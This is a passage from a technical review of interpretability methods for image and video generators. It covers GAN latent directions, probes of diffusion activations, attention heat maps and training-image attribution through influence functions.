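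To find a channel for grey hair, Wu and colleagues took images of grey-haired people and computed how many standard deviations each style value lay from its average over all generated images. A channel ranked highly if the mean of these differences was large compared with their spread. For three attributes they tested, 10 to 30 examples were often enough, whereas Shen and colleagues used 20,000 labelled codes per attribute. They then checked the 30 top-ranked channels by hand and found at least one clean single-channel control for 16 of 26 attributes, including grey hair, smiling and lipstick, but none for the other ten, which included "young" and "high cheekbones".

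They also proposed a measure of how far an edit disturbs other attributes, called Attribute Dependency. For an edit aimed at attribute $t$, it is

$$\text{AD}_t = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i\neq t}\frac{\Delta l_i}{\sigma(l_i)}\right]$$

Here $\Delta l_i$ is the size of the change in a classifier's raw score for another attribute $i$, $\sigma(l_i)$ is the standard deviation of that score over generated images, and $k$ is the number of other attributes. If an edit shifts three other scores by 0.1, 0.2 and 0.6 standard deviations, the result is 0.3. Wu and colleagues scaled every edit to change the target score by the same amount, so that a method could not score better just by making weaker edits. Editing single channels changed other attributes less than editing along directions from *GANSpace* and *InterFaceGAN* for all three target attributes compared (gender, grey hair and lipstick).

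The classifiers are imperfect measures because they were trained on photographs with the same correlations. A lipstick classifier could fail to detect lipstick on a man who was clearly wearing it. Wu and colleagues therefore measured changes in the classifiers' scores instead of relying on their labels.

### Surface normals, depth and albedo

Bhattad, McKee and Hoiem (2023), in *StyleGAN knows Normal, Depth, Albedo, and More*, found directions that make the generator output a map of a scene's physical properties rather than an altered scene. They used a StyleGAN that generates bedrooms and left its weights unchanged. A normal map shows which way each surface faces, a depth map shows how far away it is, and an albedo map shows its colour without the effects of lighting.

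For each property, they searched for one offset $d$ in W+ such that if the code $w^+$ produces a bedroom, $w^+ + d$ produces, for example, the depth map of the same bedroom. They used an existing depth predictor to make the target maps, and adjusted $d$ by gradient descent to reduce the average difference between the generator's output and these targets. The search typically used about 2,000 images and took less than two minutes. The same offset also worked for other generated bedrooms.

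StyleGAN's depth maps differed from the reference predictor's by 0.102 on average, compared with 0.124 to 0.139 for four other depth networks. This comparison favours StyleGAN, because Bhattad and colleagues had fitted its offset to the predictor they used as the reference. Its normal maps were less accurate than those of specialised networks, with an error of 0.083 against about 0.050. Albedo and shading should multiply to give the original picture. More surprisingly, although the researchers searched for these two offsets separately, StyleGAN's products were closer to the picture than those from the network that had guided the search.

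An offset in W+ contains thousands of adjustable numbers, so the search might have been able to produce any image transformation. To check this, Bhattad and colleagues searched for an offset that would swap the left and right halves of the image, and they failed to find one. This rules out the possibility that offsets can produce every transformation. But swapping halves moves content across the image, whereas computing depth or albedo leaves it in place, so the check doesn't show whether an offset could produce an arbitrary transformation that works point by point.

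Du, Kolkin and colleagues (2023), in *Generative Models: What Do They Know?*, extended the comparison to other types of generator. They used low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which adds small trainable matrices to a network's existing weights. The matrices amounted to 0.17% to 0.57% of each model's parameters. They recovered all four kinds of map (normals, depth, albedo and shading), with varying quality, from StyleGAN models, from the diffusion model Stable Diffusion and from VQGAN, which generates an image piece by piece. The exception was a StyleGAN-XL model that had been trained on ImageNet, a large and varied photograph collection. That model also generated poor images.

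Among models of faces, those that generated better images also produced more accurate normal maps. The average error was 20.0 degrees for VQGAN, 16.9 for StyleGAN2 and 15.3 for StyleGAN-XL, and their FID scores rank them in the same order. With only three models, which also differ in design, we can't tell whether image quality caused the difference in accuracy.

LoRA changes the weights, so the added matrices might have learned the task themselves. Du and colleagues tested this by training the same kind of matrices on a Stable Diffusion network with random weights, which gave poor results. The information therefore depends on earlier training, at least in that model. That training need not involve generating images, because the method worked about as well on DINOv2, which analyses images but can't generate them. Du and colleagues say it remains unclear how generators use this information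 when they make an image.

### From "changes age" to "represents age"

A direction that makes faces look older may control only a feature that correlates with age. Shen and colleagues used the same classifier to select the latent codes and to score the edited faces. If that classifier relied on grey hair, their method would find a direction for grey hair, and the edited faces would still score as older.

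Wu and colleagues found no single style channel for "young", but they found separate ones for wrinkles, glasses and grey hair. An age direction may therefore combine several traits that often occur together in photographs. The network could still represent age in a more unified way elsewhere, but a successful edit isn't evidence that it does.

Härkönen and colleagues traced several unexpected effects to the training photographs. Making a car sportier put it on an open road, while making it more of a family car put it in woods or city streets. Rotating a dog often opened its mouth. The direction they named "wrinkles" aged adults but had no significant effect on a child, and the lipstick edit did little to male faces. A name based on a few examples may therefore not describe what the direction does to other images. The face model had no component for moving a face sideways, because its training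 photographs were carefully aligned.

Choosing directions by eye also risks picking edits that look meaningful on a few pictures only by luck. *GANSpace* offers 87,552 candidate edits for one face model (512 components times 171 possible ranges of consecutive layers), not counting different strengths. The comparison shows that the leading components differ from random directions as a group, but it doesn't test whether the name given to any one edit is accurate.

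All these results concern images the GAN generated. To edit a real photograph, a researcher must first find a code that reproduces it, which is called inversion. Such a code may not exist. Wu and colleagues found that searching in S reproduced photographs most accurately and searching in W least accurately, but edits looked most natural in W and least natural in S. The larger spaces contain many codes that the mapping network would never produce, and directions found using codes it does produce may not work on them. Wu and colleagues got a better balance between accuracy and natural edits by using a trained encoder to estimate the code and then refining it for only 50 steps. The offsets that Bhattad and colleagues found did not reliably produce the right maps for inverted photographs.

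### The move to diffusion models

Inversion and the fixed range of images a GAN can make still limit the editing of real photographs, according to *GeoNaviDiff* (2026), which tries to transfer GAN-style controls to diffusion models. *Unfolding Generative Flows with Koopman Operators* (2025) describes the same shift, from finding directions in GANs to asking whether such techniques extend to diffusion and related models.

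*Probing Perceptual Priors of MLLMs via Gibbs Sampling with Interpretable Generative Controls* (2026) uses adjustable images in experiments on multimodal language models. Earlier versions of the experiment used StyleGAN with *GANSpace*. The new version uses SliderSpace, a tool that finds named controls in diffusion models, because many *GANSpace* directions remain entangled and the diffusion model FLUX makes more realistic and varied images.

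Researchers still study GAN directions. In *LatentGandr*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) compute principal components separately for different neighbourhoods of a latent space, since one global set may not follow the space's curvature. They also argue that diffusion models' latent spaces are generally harder to interpret than those of GANs, because the image forms over many denoising steps and the starting noise has no clearly meaningful axes.

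## What can be read from a diffusion model's activations before the picture is finished?

A diffusion model builds its picture over many denoising steps, so a researcher can fit a separate probe at each step to see when a property of the finished picture becomes readable. Many samplers leave out the fresh noise that Ho and colleagues added at every step, so the prompt and the starting noise determine the whole picture. The denoiser's input then contains information about the final scene from the start, but possibly in a form that no simple probe can use.

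### Foreground objects and depth

Chen, Viégas and Wattenberg (2023), in *Beyond Surface Statistics*, asked whether Stable Diffusion represents the layout of the scenes it draws. The version they studied was trained on flat images without depth data. They generated 1,000 images with 15 denoising steps each and discarded those that were offensive, corrupted, without depth or without a clear foreground object. That left 246 images for fitting the probes and 371 for testing them. They produced the labels by running two existing vision models on the finished images, one to mark the most prominent object and the other to estimate the relative depth of every pixel.

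The probes were linear and used the outputs of the denoiser's self-attention layers. Each probe made one prediction per position in a layer's grid, and the researchers enlarged this map to the size of the picture. They scored the object maps with the Dice coefficient, which is twice the overlap of two masks divided by the sum of their areas. Two 100-pixel masks that share 84 pixels score 0.84. For depth, they used the root mean squared error, where lower is better.

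Stable Diffusion denoises a compressed version of the image, and a separate network, the variational autoencoder (VAE), turns the result into pixels. Chen and colleagues also fitted probes to the VAE to see whether the compressed image already showed the layout.

| Activations probed | Step | Object overlap (Dice) | Depth error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained denoiser | 5 | 0.84 | 0.53 |
| Trained denoiser | 15 | 0.85 | 0.47 |
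| Denoiser with random weights, best result | 15 | 0.30 | 0.95 |
| VAE | 5 | 0.15 | 0.96 |
| VAE | 15 | 0.71 | 0.84 |

Probe scores on the denoiser's activations rose steeply over the first five steps and then hardly changed. In some pictures, the probes could recover the main object's outline at step 2, when the decoded image still looked like noise to a person. The vision model for depth failed on the partly denoised images until step 11. This comparison favors the probes, because they were trained on activations from the step being tested, while the vision model was trained on clean pictures. The low VAE scores at step 5 are better evidence that the denoiser makes the layout easier to read.

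To test whether the picture depends on this information, Chen and colleagues shifted each object's mask by 90 to 120 pixels in both directions. During the first five steps, they used gradient descent to adjust the activations in the self-attention layers of the U-Net's second half until the probe predicted the shifted mask. They kept the prompt and starting noise the same. Over 1,855 attempts, the object in the new picture overlapped the shifted mask with a median score of 0.69, compared with 0.46 for the object in the original picture. A similar change to the depth map, made during the first three steps, cut the median depth error from 1.02 to 0.63.

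So the picture depends on the activations that the probes used. It is less clear which part of them matters, because the optimiser rescales the change to each unit separately and can move the activations in a direction other than the probe's. Interventions late in denoising could not effectively move the object, which suggests its position was settled by then.

### Objects that fail to appear

Image models sometimes leave out an object named in the prompt. Baek, Lew and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing and Correcting Concept Omission in Multimodal Diffusion Transformers*, looked for signs of this in FLUX.1-dev. Text and image tokens in this model share an attention operation, so the vector for the word "car" changes as the picture forms.

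Baek and colleagues generated images from prompts such as "a photo of a car and a book" and used two vision models to check which objects appeared, keeping only the cases where both agreed. Each layer of FLUX runs several attention operations in parallel, called heads. For each of the 1,368 heads, they trained a linear probe to detect whether an object was missing from the image, using the object word's key, a vector that affects how strongly other tokens attend to that word. In the early layers, the probes were close to chance. In the middle layers, the best probe reached 91.0% accuracy, and those for 300 heads exceeded 80%.

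These scores come from intermediate denoising steps, so they don't provide an early warning. By that stage, the estimated final picture, $\hat{x}_0$, already matched the finished one on whether the object was present in 96.5% of cases, so an object detector could have found most of the omissions without access to activations. At early steps the two matched in only 40.9% of cases, and the probes classified almost every object as missing, including those that later appeared.

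Baek and colleagues also computed the average difference between the keys of missing and present objects, and added this "missing" direction to the keys during the first 15 of 30 steps. This raised the share of images with every requested object from 81% to 92% for two objects and from 18% to 40% for six. Adding the opposite direction instead lowered the shares to 72% and 2%. A random direction also raised the six-object share, to 30%, so about half of that gain did not depend on the probed information.

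A more specific test used 100 images with an omitted object. Changing the omitted object's token made the object appear in 70 of them, while changing the tokens of objects already present made it appear in only 14. Baek and colleagues conclude that the "missing" direction makes the model "aware" of the omission. A simpler explanation is that the direction draws more attention to words whose objects aren't in the picture yet. The method sometimes produced extra copies of an object.

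### Motion and gravity in video models

Video models have to represent motion as well as layout, and they often get the motion wrong. *Does Physics Live in the Activations?* (Kneifl, Skalski and colleagues, 2026) cites a series of benchmarks in which generated videos look realistic but break basic physical rules. The models could lack the relevant information, or they could have it and fail to use it.

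Esmati, Nath and colleagues (2026), in *The Invisible Hand of Physics*, studied activations for pairs of existing videos, one physically plausible and one not. In an implausible video, an object might vanish or change shape. Because the models had not generated these videos, they ran the sampler backwards from the clean video to noise while recording the activations of every transformer block (a repeated group of layers). They did this in three models, WAN-1.3B, CogVideoX-2B and LTX-2B.

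When videos were halfway to noise, linear probes on WAN's activations identified implausible ones with 81.27% average accuracy. Probes on the compressed video alone scored 50%, which is chance. The compressed video must still contain the information in a more complicated form, since it is the denoiser's only source of information about the video. Probes on V-JEPA 2, a model trained to predict parts of videos instead of generating them, averaged 71.36%. However, Kneifl and colleagues cite a study by Punzo and others in which V-JEPA did best.

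The result also depended on how many steps the researchers used to run the sampler backwards. With 100 steps the probes reached 82% on WAN, but with 20 they reached only 57%, although the recovered video still looked much like the original. Esmati and colleagues conclude that physical information is readable only when the activations stay close to the path the model would follow to generate that video.

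Kneifl and colleagues could still read motion accurately with a simpler procedure that leaves this path. They simulated 200 videos each of rolling, colliding and thrown balls, so they knew the exact speed and gravity in every video. They mixed each video with noise, ran the denoiser once and averaged the activations of the tokens around the ball. They then fitted linear probes to these averages and scored them with $R^2$, which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for predictions no better than always guessing the mean. As a baseline, they fitted the same kind of probe to the denoiser's input, the noisy video and its clean first frame.

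| Model | Speed of a rolling ball: activations | Speed: input | Gravity on a thrown ball: activations | Gravity: input |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wan 2.1 | 0.98 | 0.84 | 0.92 | 0.27 |
| CogVideoX-1.5 | 0.98 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.21 |
| Open-Sora 2.0 | 0.91 | 0.78 | 0.61 | 0.30 |

These scores are for an equal mixture of video and noise. The speed scores alone are weak evidence of what the denoiser computes, because most of that information was already readable in the input. The gravity scores are stronger evidence, because gravity can't be worked out from a single frame, so the denoiser must combine information from several. The result is stored mainly in the tokens near the ball, and averaging over all tokens lowered the gravity scores to between 0.13 and 0.23. To find the right tokens, however, the researchers used the ball's position from the simulator, which is not available for ordinary videos.

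Kneifl and colleagues also tested whether one probed direction affects generation. They took starting noise that normally produced a ball rolling left and pushed the activations along the probe's "right" direction. This reversed the ball more often than a prompt asking for rightward motion, which worked in 30% of cases for Wan, 4% for Open-Sora and 1.7% for CogVideoX. Pushing towards the left never reversed it. They could not steer other quantities this way, so there is no comparable causal evidence for gravity.

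A model can represent all this and still generate videos that violate physics. In both studies the denoiser processed motion already in the video, whereas in ordinary generation it has to produce motion from pure noise. It is trained to denoise videos accurately, which doesn't directly reward obeying physical laws. Kneifl and colleagues also point out that their probes read physical states without testing whether the law connecting those states holds. If a generated ball hit a fixed wall at 2 metres per second and bounced back at 3, a probe could read both speeds correctly even though the ball's kinetic energy had grown by a factor of 2.25.

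Information can also be easiest to read from a block that has little influence on the output. Esmati and colleagues added noise to one block of WAN at a time and found that blocks 3 to 5 had the largest effect on the plausibility of the generated video, while probe accuracy peaked at block 22. However, they measured plausibility with their own probes, so a general loss of video quality may explain part of the effect.

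### A language model that answers questions about activations

For all these probes, the researcher chose a question before fitting the probe. Yamamoto, Yoshida and Shimizu (2026), in *Interpreting Diffusion Model Activations in Natural Language*, instead trained a language model to answer open questions about activations. They called it the Diffusion-specific Activation Oracle, after similar tools for language models, and applied it to the diffusion transformer Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium.

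A layer of that model has 1,024 image tokens. A small convolutional network condenses their activations into 64 vectors, which replace 64 tokens in the input of the language model Llama 3.1 8B. A question in ordinary words follows, and Llama answers it. Training adjusts the convolutional network and small LoRA matrices added to Llama's weights, but not the diffusion model.

For training data, Yamamoto and colleagues generated one image from each of 500,000 prompts and had another language model, GPT-5.6 Luna, write roughly five questions with answers for each image. Two of the five were about things stated in the prompt, and the other three were about details the prompt left open. For the prompt "capital letter a", one such question was what colour the letter is, and the answer was dark green. The full set had 2,499,010 question-answer pairs. The researchers trained separate oracles for steps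 6, 13 and 21 of the 28-step process.

They tested the oracles on 6,000 questions about 1,000 new images. In the controls, the oracle received either no activations or activations shuffled between questions. They also gave a vision-language model the final picture as estimated at the same step. The table shows the share of answers at step 6 that the language model Gemini 3.8 Flash judged correct.

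| Information given with the question | Stated in the prompt | Left open by the prompt |
|---|---|---|
| No activations | 12.2% | 35.9% |
| Shuffled activations | 22.2% | 37.5% |
| Estimated picture | 24.0% | 43.5% |
| Correct activations | 55.3% | 66.6% |

A language model trained on millions of answers can learn to guess what pictures usually contain. In a control without any activations, the oracle still answered 35.9% of the questions about open details correctly, more than half its full score. The researchers had tried to remove guessable questions by having GPT-5.6 Luna answer each image-specific question without the prompt or the picture, and replacing the question if the answer was correct and sufficiently confident. For open details, they replaced questions only when confidence was high, so many questions that reward a good guess probably remained.

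The 29-point gain over shuffled activations depends on the particular image. But the activations contain information about the prompt as well as the emerging picture, and shuffling removes both. If the oracle can detect that the prompt asked for a chef in a kitchen, it may correctly guess details of the clothing without reading them from the activations.

Yamamoto and colleagues partly address this by giving the prompt to two other models, one of which also received the estimated picture. The oracle answered more questions about open details correctly than either model at all three steps. However, neither had trained on Stable Diffusion's pictures, while the oracle had trained on half a million of them and could have learned what Stable Diffusion usually produces for a given prompt. A stronger control would be the same language model trained on prompts alone. Another would be to compare two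 pictures made from the same prompt with different starting noise, since a typical answer can't be right for both if the pictures differ.

### Which properties become readable first

On questions about details that the prompt left open, the oracles' accuracy tended to rise from step 6 to step 21. Yamamoto and colleagues divided these questions into 12 categories and compared the gains. Accuracy changed least for lighting, viewpoint, and the presence and placement of objects, which suggests that much of this information is readable by step 6. It rose more for textures, clothing, hair, colours and the exact identity of objects. Most of the improvement for colour and material came between steps 6 and 13, while accuracy on the number of objects improved most between steps 13 and 21.

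This order agrees with the probing results of Chen and colleagues, in which layout appeared early, but the gains are an imperfect guide to when each property forms. Questions about presence usually have a yes-or-no answer, so guessing already scores well and leaves less room to improve. A low score at step 6 is only weak evidence that the information is absent, as with any failed probe. An oracle trained at one step became less accurate at distant steps, which indicates that the way the activations represent the picture changes during denoising.

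### Steering through the oracle

If the oracle relied only on typical scenes, changing the activations to produce a desired answer should not reliably change the picture. Yamamoto and colleagues tested this by training LoRA matrices inside the diffusion model until the oracle ranked, for example, "pencil" above "photography" as the medium of the image at step 6. They did this for eight attributes, including four artistic styles, golden-hour lighting and rain.

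They compared this method with one that used a vision-language model in place of the oracle, and with Concept Sliders, which trains similar matrices from pairs of phrases. A method can succeed just by replacing the whole scene, so they limited the average change in the pictures, as measured by DreamSim, a learned measure of visual difference. Within each limit, they chose the steering strength that succeeded most often. The table gives the average share of pictures that showed the desired attribute.

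| Method | Change up to 0.3 | Change up to 0.4 | Change up to 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vision-language model | 16.4% | 27.3% | 31.2% |
| Concept Sliders | 16.8% | 56.6% | 75.8% |
| Activation oracle | 40.6% | 67.6% | 81.2% |

The oracle's advantage over Concept Sliders was largest at the strictest limit, where the oracle did best on seven of the eight attributes. Part of this advantage may come from the choice of strengths. The researchers tried six for the oracle, including one at half the training strength, but only four for Concept Sliders, none below the training strength. Concept Sliders may have lacked a setting gentle enough for the strictest limit. The test was also small, with 32 prompts per attribute, and the researchers used the same prompts to choose the strengths and report the results.

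Gradients passed through the oracle can also identify the parts of the diffusion model that matter for an attribute. Yamamoto and colleagues used them to score 1,375 components, then replaced the outputs of the highest-scoring components with outputs from a second picture whose prompt differed in one attribute, such as a blue door instead of a red one. Replacing four components transferred the attribute in 56% of cases, and replacing 32 did so in 86%. With the same numbers of randomly chosen components, the rates were 8% and 13%. This result is hard to explain as guessing from typical scenes, because the oracle's answers must depend on components that help produce the attribute. Each oracle took about nine days to train on one GPU, and the researchers have tested the method on only one diffusion model.

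## Which prompt words and training images does a generated picture depend on?

A generated picture depends on the prompt, the starting noise and the training images that shaped the denoiser's weights. Attribution methods try to identify which words or training images mattered for a particular picture. Claims about words are much easier to check than claims about training images, because a researcher can change a word and generate the picture again in seconds. To check what a training image contributed, she has to retrain the model without it.

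### Heat maps for words

In cross-attention, each position $i$ in the image has a query vector $q_i$, and each prompt token $j$ has a key $k_j$ and a value $v_j$. The layer turns the match between query and key into a weight, then uses the weights to mix the values:

$$A_{ij} = \frac{\exp(q_i^\top k_j/\sqrt{d})}{\sum_{j'}\exp(q_i^\top k_{j'}/\sqrt{d})}, \qquad o_i = \sum_j A_{ij}v_j$$

Here $d$ is the dimension of the key vectors, and the weights for each position add up to 1. Plotting one word's weights at every position shows where the image attends to that word.

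In *What the DAAM* (2022), Tang and colleagues combined these maps for Stable Diffusion. One picture involves a great many of them, because each cross-attention layer has several heads and runs at every denoising step. DAAM enlarges the maps to a common size and adds them up over steps $t$, layers $l$ and heads $h$:

$$D_j(x,y)=\sum_{t}\sum_{l}\sum_{h} \tilde A^{(t,l,h)}_{j}(x,y)$$

If the map for "car" is bright in one area, the positions there gave "car" a lot of attention in total. The sum doesn't show at which denoising steps or in which heads this happened.

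A token's contribution to the output also depends on its value vector, not only on its attention weight. Suppose a position gives one token a weight of 0.9 and another 0.1, but their value vectors have lengths 0.1 and 2. Their contributions then have lengths 0.09 and 0.2, so the token with less attention changes the output more. The text encoder has also already mixed information between tokens, so the token for "car" may carry the colour from "red".

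Diffusion transformers with joint attention have no separate cross-attention layer, but a researcher can still extract the part of the attention matrix in which image tokens attend to text. *ConceptAttention* (2025), by Helbling, Meral and colleagues, uses the output vectors of the attention layers instead of the weights. The researcher adds a token for a concept such as "sky", which need not appear in the prompt. This token attends to the image tokens, but they don't attend to it, so the picture stays the same. The dot products of its output vector with those of the image tokens form a heat map. The map shows where the network represents sky, but it can't show that a word in the prompt caused the sky to appear there.

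### Attention to the chat template

Recent image models often use a chat-style language model as the text encoder. The encoder wraps the user's prompt in a template of fixed instructions and markers for the start and end of each turn. The denoiser receives some or all of these template tokens along with the prompt. *Text Template Tokens Are Implicit Semantic Registers in Diffusion Transformers* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) measures how much attention these tokens get.

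In FLUX.2, a model with 32 billion parameters, the tokens of the fixed instruction template receive 92% of the attention from image tokens to text tokens. The most-attended token was often the word "that" in these instructions. The share is partly due to the template's length, since it has 33 tokens and the test prompts had about eight. The table compares the measured shares with those the template would get if every text token received equal attention. It includes Qwen-Image, an Alibaba model that keeps only five template tokens.

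| Model and prompts | Average prompt tokens | Template tokens | Template share, measured | Template share, if equal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FLUX.2, short prompts | 8.1 | 33 | 92% | 80% |
| Qwen-Image, short prompts | 7.9 | 5 | 76% | 39% |
| Qwen-Image, long prompts | 82.1 | 5 | 29% | 6% |

The template attracts more than its share of attention in every case, but it receives most of the attention only when the prompt is short. Researchers use the term "attention sinks" for tokens that draw a lot of attention but carry little content. In FLUX.2, image tokens also attend mainly to one another. The words of the prompt receive only 1.6% of the image tokens' total attention, and a word heat map shows only that part.

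The template tokens carry little information about the prompt when they enter the denoiser. Li and colleagues replaced them with their average over 100 other prompts and generated pictures for 40 new prompts. The median similarity to the original pictures was 0.99, although a few pictures lost their object or showed a different number of objects.

The template tokens also become important inside the denoiser. Li and colleagues ran a fast version of Qwen-Image for one denoising step and blocked some of these tokens' attention. The image still showed an apple when the template tokens could not attend to the prompt, but the apple disappeared when they could not attend to the image tokens in the first two blocks. The researchers infer that the image tokens read the prompt in the first block, and that the template tokens copy the object's identity from the image tokens in the second. Later blocks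 can then read it from the template.

They also tried to turn the apple into a banana by copying the queries, keys and values of chosen heads from a run with the other prompt. Copying the heads that attended least to the prompt produced a banana after about 18% of the 1,440 heads had been copied, but copying those that attended most did not. A head's attention to the prompt is therefore a poor guide to its influence on the object. However, the copied vectors included those of the image tokens, which may have held the information about the banana. When the researchers swapped only the template tokens' vectors, the apple soon broke down but no banana appeared. The template tokens therefore seem necessary for keeping the object, but the experiments don't show that they hold most of the information about it.

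Li and colleagues switched off 288 attention heads for the last 80% of the denoising steps and measured how often the pictures matched their prompts. The score was 76.1 with all heads on, 75.5 without the heads that attended most to the prompt, 69.6 without those that attended most to the template, and 51.3 without a random set. Word heat maps that add up attention to a word therefore give most weight to the heads that, after the early steps, mattered least for getting the object right.

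A heat map can still help find the car in a picture. To find out whether the picture depends on the word "car", the researcher has to change the word, or its token, and keep the starting noise the same. Baek and colleagues did this in their tests on omitted objects, described earlier.

### Estimating the effect of a training image

A generated picture depends on a training image if the picture would have been different had the model not been trained on that image. Retraining the model without each image in turn would measure this dependence, but a dataset of 50,000 images would need 50,000 extra training runs. Influence functions estimate it from the trained model, without retraining. *Influence Functions for Scalable Data Attribution in Diffusion Models* (Mlodozeniec, Immer and colleagues, 2024) adapted them to diffusion models.

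Let $\ell(\theta,x_n)$ be the loss on training image $n$ when the network has weights $\theta$, and let $L(\theta)$ be the average loss over all $N$ images. The estimate takes four steps.

1. Assume that training has found weights $\theta^*$ that minimise $L$, so the gradient of $L$ is zero there.
2. Reduce the importance of image $j$ by a small amount $\varepsilon$. The objective becomes $L(\theta)-\varepsilon\,\ell(\theta,x_j)$. At its new minimum $\theta_\varepsilon$, the two gradients balance: $\nabla L(\theta_\varepsilon)=\varepsilon\nabla\ell(\theta_\varepsilon,x_j)$.
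3. Close to $\theta^*$, the gradient of $L$ is approximately $H(\theta_\varepsilon-\theta^*)$. Here $H$ is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of $L$, which describes how steeply the loss curves in each direction. Solving for the weights gives $\theta_\varepsilon-\theta^*\approx\varepsilon H^{-1}\nabla\ell(\theta^*,x_j)$.
4. Leaving the image out completely means $\varepsilon=1/N$. If $m(\theta,x')$ is some measurement on a generated picture $x'$, multiplying the change in the weights by the gradient of $m$ gives the estimated change in the measurement:

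$$\Delta m \approx \frac{1}{N}\,\nabla m(\theta^*,x')^\top H^{-1}\,\nabla\ell(\theta^*,x_j)$$

For example, suppose a model has a single weight $\theta$ and a loss of $\tfrac12(\theta-x)^2$ on each training number $x$. Training on 1, 2 and 6 gives a weight of 3, their mean. The Hessian is 1 and the gradient for 6 is −3, so the estimated change from leaving out the 6 is −3/3 = −1, to a weight of 2. The true mean of 1 and 2 is 1.5. The estimated change has the right direction but is too small, because the estimate is accurate only for small changes to the data and this one removes a third of it.

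For the measurement $m$, Mlodozeniec and colleagues mainly use the denoising loss on the picture. A training image counts as influential if leaving it out would raise that loss. This loss and the other measurements they use stand in for the probability of generating the picture, which would be the natural choice but takes a lot of computation to obtain from a diffusion model.

### Why the Hessian needs an approximation

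The Hessian has one row and one column for every weight. For the 38.3-million-weight network that Mlodozeniec and colleagues used on small photographs, it would have about 1.5 × 10¹⁵ entries and fill nearly six petabytes, which makes it impractical to store or invert.

Kronecker-factored approximate curvature (K-FAC) shrinks the Hessian in three stages. The first treats the network's output as linear in its weights near the trained weights $\theta^*$, which removes the need for the network's own second derivatives. The second ignores interactions between layers, so each layer has a separate block. The third writes each block as a product of two much smaller matrices, one computed from the layer's inputs and the other from the gradients at its outputs. For a layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs, this replaces a block of 10¹² entries with two matrices of a million entries each. The inverse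 of the approximated Hessian took up 1.57 gigabytes.

An older method, TRAK, instead compresses each gradient into a shorter vector by random projection and builds its matrix from those vectors. Both methods add a small constant to the diagonal of the matrix to make the inversion stable. TRAK's results depend heavily on this constant, and tuning it requires retraining many models. Mlodozeniec and colleagues found that K-FAC worked reasonably well with any sufficiently small value.

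### Checking the estimates against retrained models

The usual test is the linear datamodeling score (LDS). A researcher draws many random subsets of the training data, often half of it each time, and trains a new model on each one. For a chosen picture $x$, she then compares two lists. One holds the actual loss $f(x,\theta_m)$ of each retrained model, and the other holds the predictions, which are the sums of the attribution scores $\tau_i$ of the images in each subset $S_m$:

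$$\text{LDS}(x) = \rho\Big(\{f(x,\theta_m)\}_{m=1}^{M},\ \Big\{\textstyle\sum_{i\in S_m}\tau_i\Big\}_{m=1}^{M}\Big)$$

The function $\rho$ is Spearman's rank correlation, which compares only the order of the two lists. If four retrained models rank 1, 2, 3, 4 by actual loss and 1, 3, 2, 4 by prediction, the score is 0.8, or 80%. A method with no predictive value would score about 0. Two models trained on the same subset differ because of randomness in training, so careful tests average over several models per subset.

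### Attribution at one denoising step

A single score per training image can't show which part of a picture the image affected. *The Journey, Not the Destination* (Georgiev, Vendrow and colleagues, 2023) therefore adapts TRAK to one denoising step at a time. At step $t$, the method adds noise of the matching strength to the current estimate of the picture, then estimates which training images affect the loss on it.

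The results can track when a particular property appears. In one run of 1,000 steps, counted down from 1,000, the chance that the finished picture would show a horse rose sharply between steps 650 and 500. At about step 575, horses began to appear among the training images with the most positive influence. After step 500, they also appeared among those with the most negative influence. Georgiev and colleagues suggest that by then the picture was certain to show a horse, so the remaining competition was between horses of different colours. They could also attribute just a patch of the picture, such as one object.

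Researchers tested the scores by removing up to 1,000 of the top-ranked images, retraining the model, and using the new model only between steps 400 and 300. This changed the distribution of finished pictures more than removing the images that looked most like the target did. The method takes a lot of computation, since the scores for CIFAR-10, a set of 50,000 tiny photographs, came from 100 trained models.

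### Comparing noise estimates directly

Lin, Tao and colleagues (2024), in *Diffusion Attribution Score*, object to using the loss as the measurement. Suppose the true noise at some pixel is 0, the original model estimates 1, and the retrained model estimates −1. Both have a squared error of 1, so the loss has not changed at all, although the two outputs differ by 2. Their Diffusion Attribution Score (DAS) estimates the squared difference between the outputs themselves:

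$$\mathbb{E}_{\epsilon,t}\big[\lVert \epsilon_\theta(x_t,t)-\epsilon_{\theta_{\setminus i}}(x_t,t)\rVert^2\big]$$

Here $\theta_{\setminus i}$ is the weights after training without image $i$. DAS estimates them by a formula like the one above, with a correction for images that strongly affect the fit. In the three-number example, this correction divides the estimated change of 1 by 1 − 1/3, which gives the true value of 1.5. Because DAS is a squared distance, it is never negative, so it doesn't show whether a training image made the picture more or less likely.

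In a small experiment, Lin and colleagues regenerated 60 pictures after removing 1,000 random training images. The change in the pictures correlated more strongly with the change in noise estimates (0.485) than with the change in loss (0.257).

Their main test used the LDS with generated pictures. It included the single-step method of Georgiev and colleagues and D-TRAK, Zheng and others' version of TRAK. CIFAR-2 is a two-class subset of CIFAR-10, and the ArtBench sets contain paintings in two or five styles.

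| Dataset | Training images | Single-step TRAK | TRAK | D-TRAK | DAS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-2 | 5,000 | 12.2% | 15.9% | 25.7% | 30.7% |
| CIFAR-10 | 50,000 | 7.3% | 10.3% | 16.1% | 23.7% |
| ArtBench-2 | 5,000 | 11.4% | 20.0% | 26.5% | 32.3% |
| ArtBench-5 | 12,500 | 13.3% | 19.5% | 23.9% | 32.8% |

Ranking training images by visual similarity did far worse. Scores based on CLIP, a network that matches pictures with text, reached at most 8.7%. The table is unfair to the single-step method because it tests predictions for the whole picture. Lin and colleagues also judged DAS by how well it predicts changes in loss, which is odd because they had argued that the loss misses changes in the output. They defend this with a proof that both measures give the same ranking, but the proof assumes that the retrained model estimates noise as well as possible.

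A separate test avoids the problem by removing the 1,000 training images that each method ranked highest, retraining the model, and generating the pictures again from the same noise. On CIFAR-2, the average distance between the old and new pictures was 5.90 for TRAK, 8.97 for D-TRAK and 10.58 for DAS.

This comparison doesn't include K-FAC influence. In Mlodozeniec and colleagues' own tests, K-FAC influence beat TRAK in every setting, and it also beat D-TRAK when they used the loss as the measurement. The two studies used different retrained models, so we can't tell from their scores whether K-FAC influence or DAS is better.

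### Wrong formulas that predict better

D-TRAK scores much higher than TRAK, but it has no theoretical justification. Zheng and others replaced the training loss in TRAK's formula, $\lVert\epsilon-\epsilon_\theta\rVert^2$, with $\lVert\epsilon_\theta\rVert^2$, as if the true noise were always zero. The network was never trained to minimize that quantity, yet the change raised the score on CIFAR-2 from 15.9% to 25.7%.

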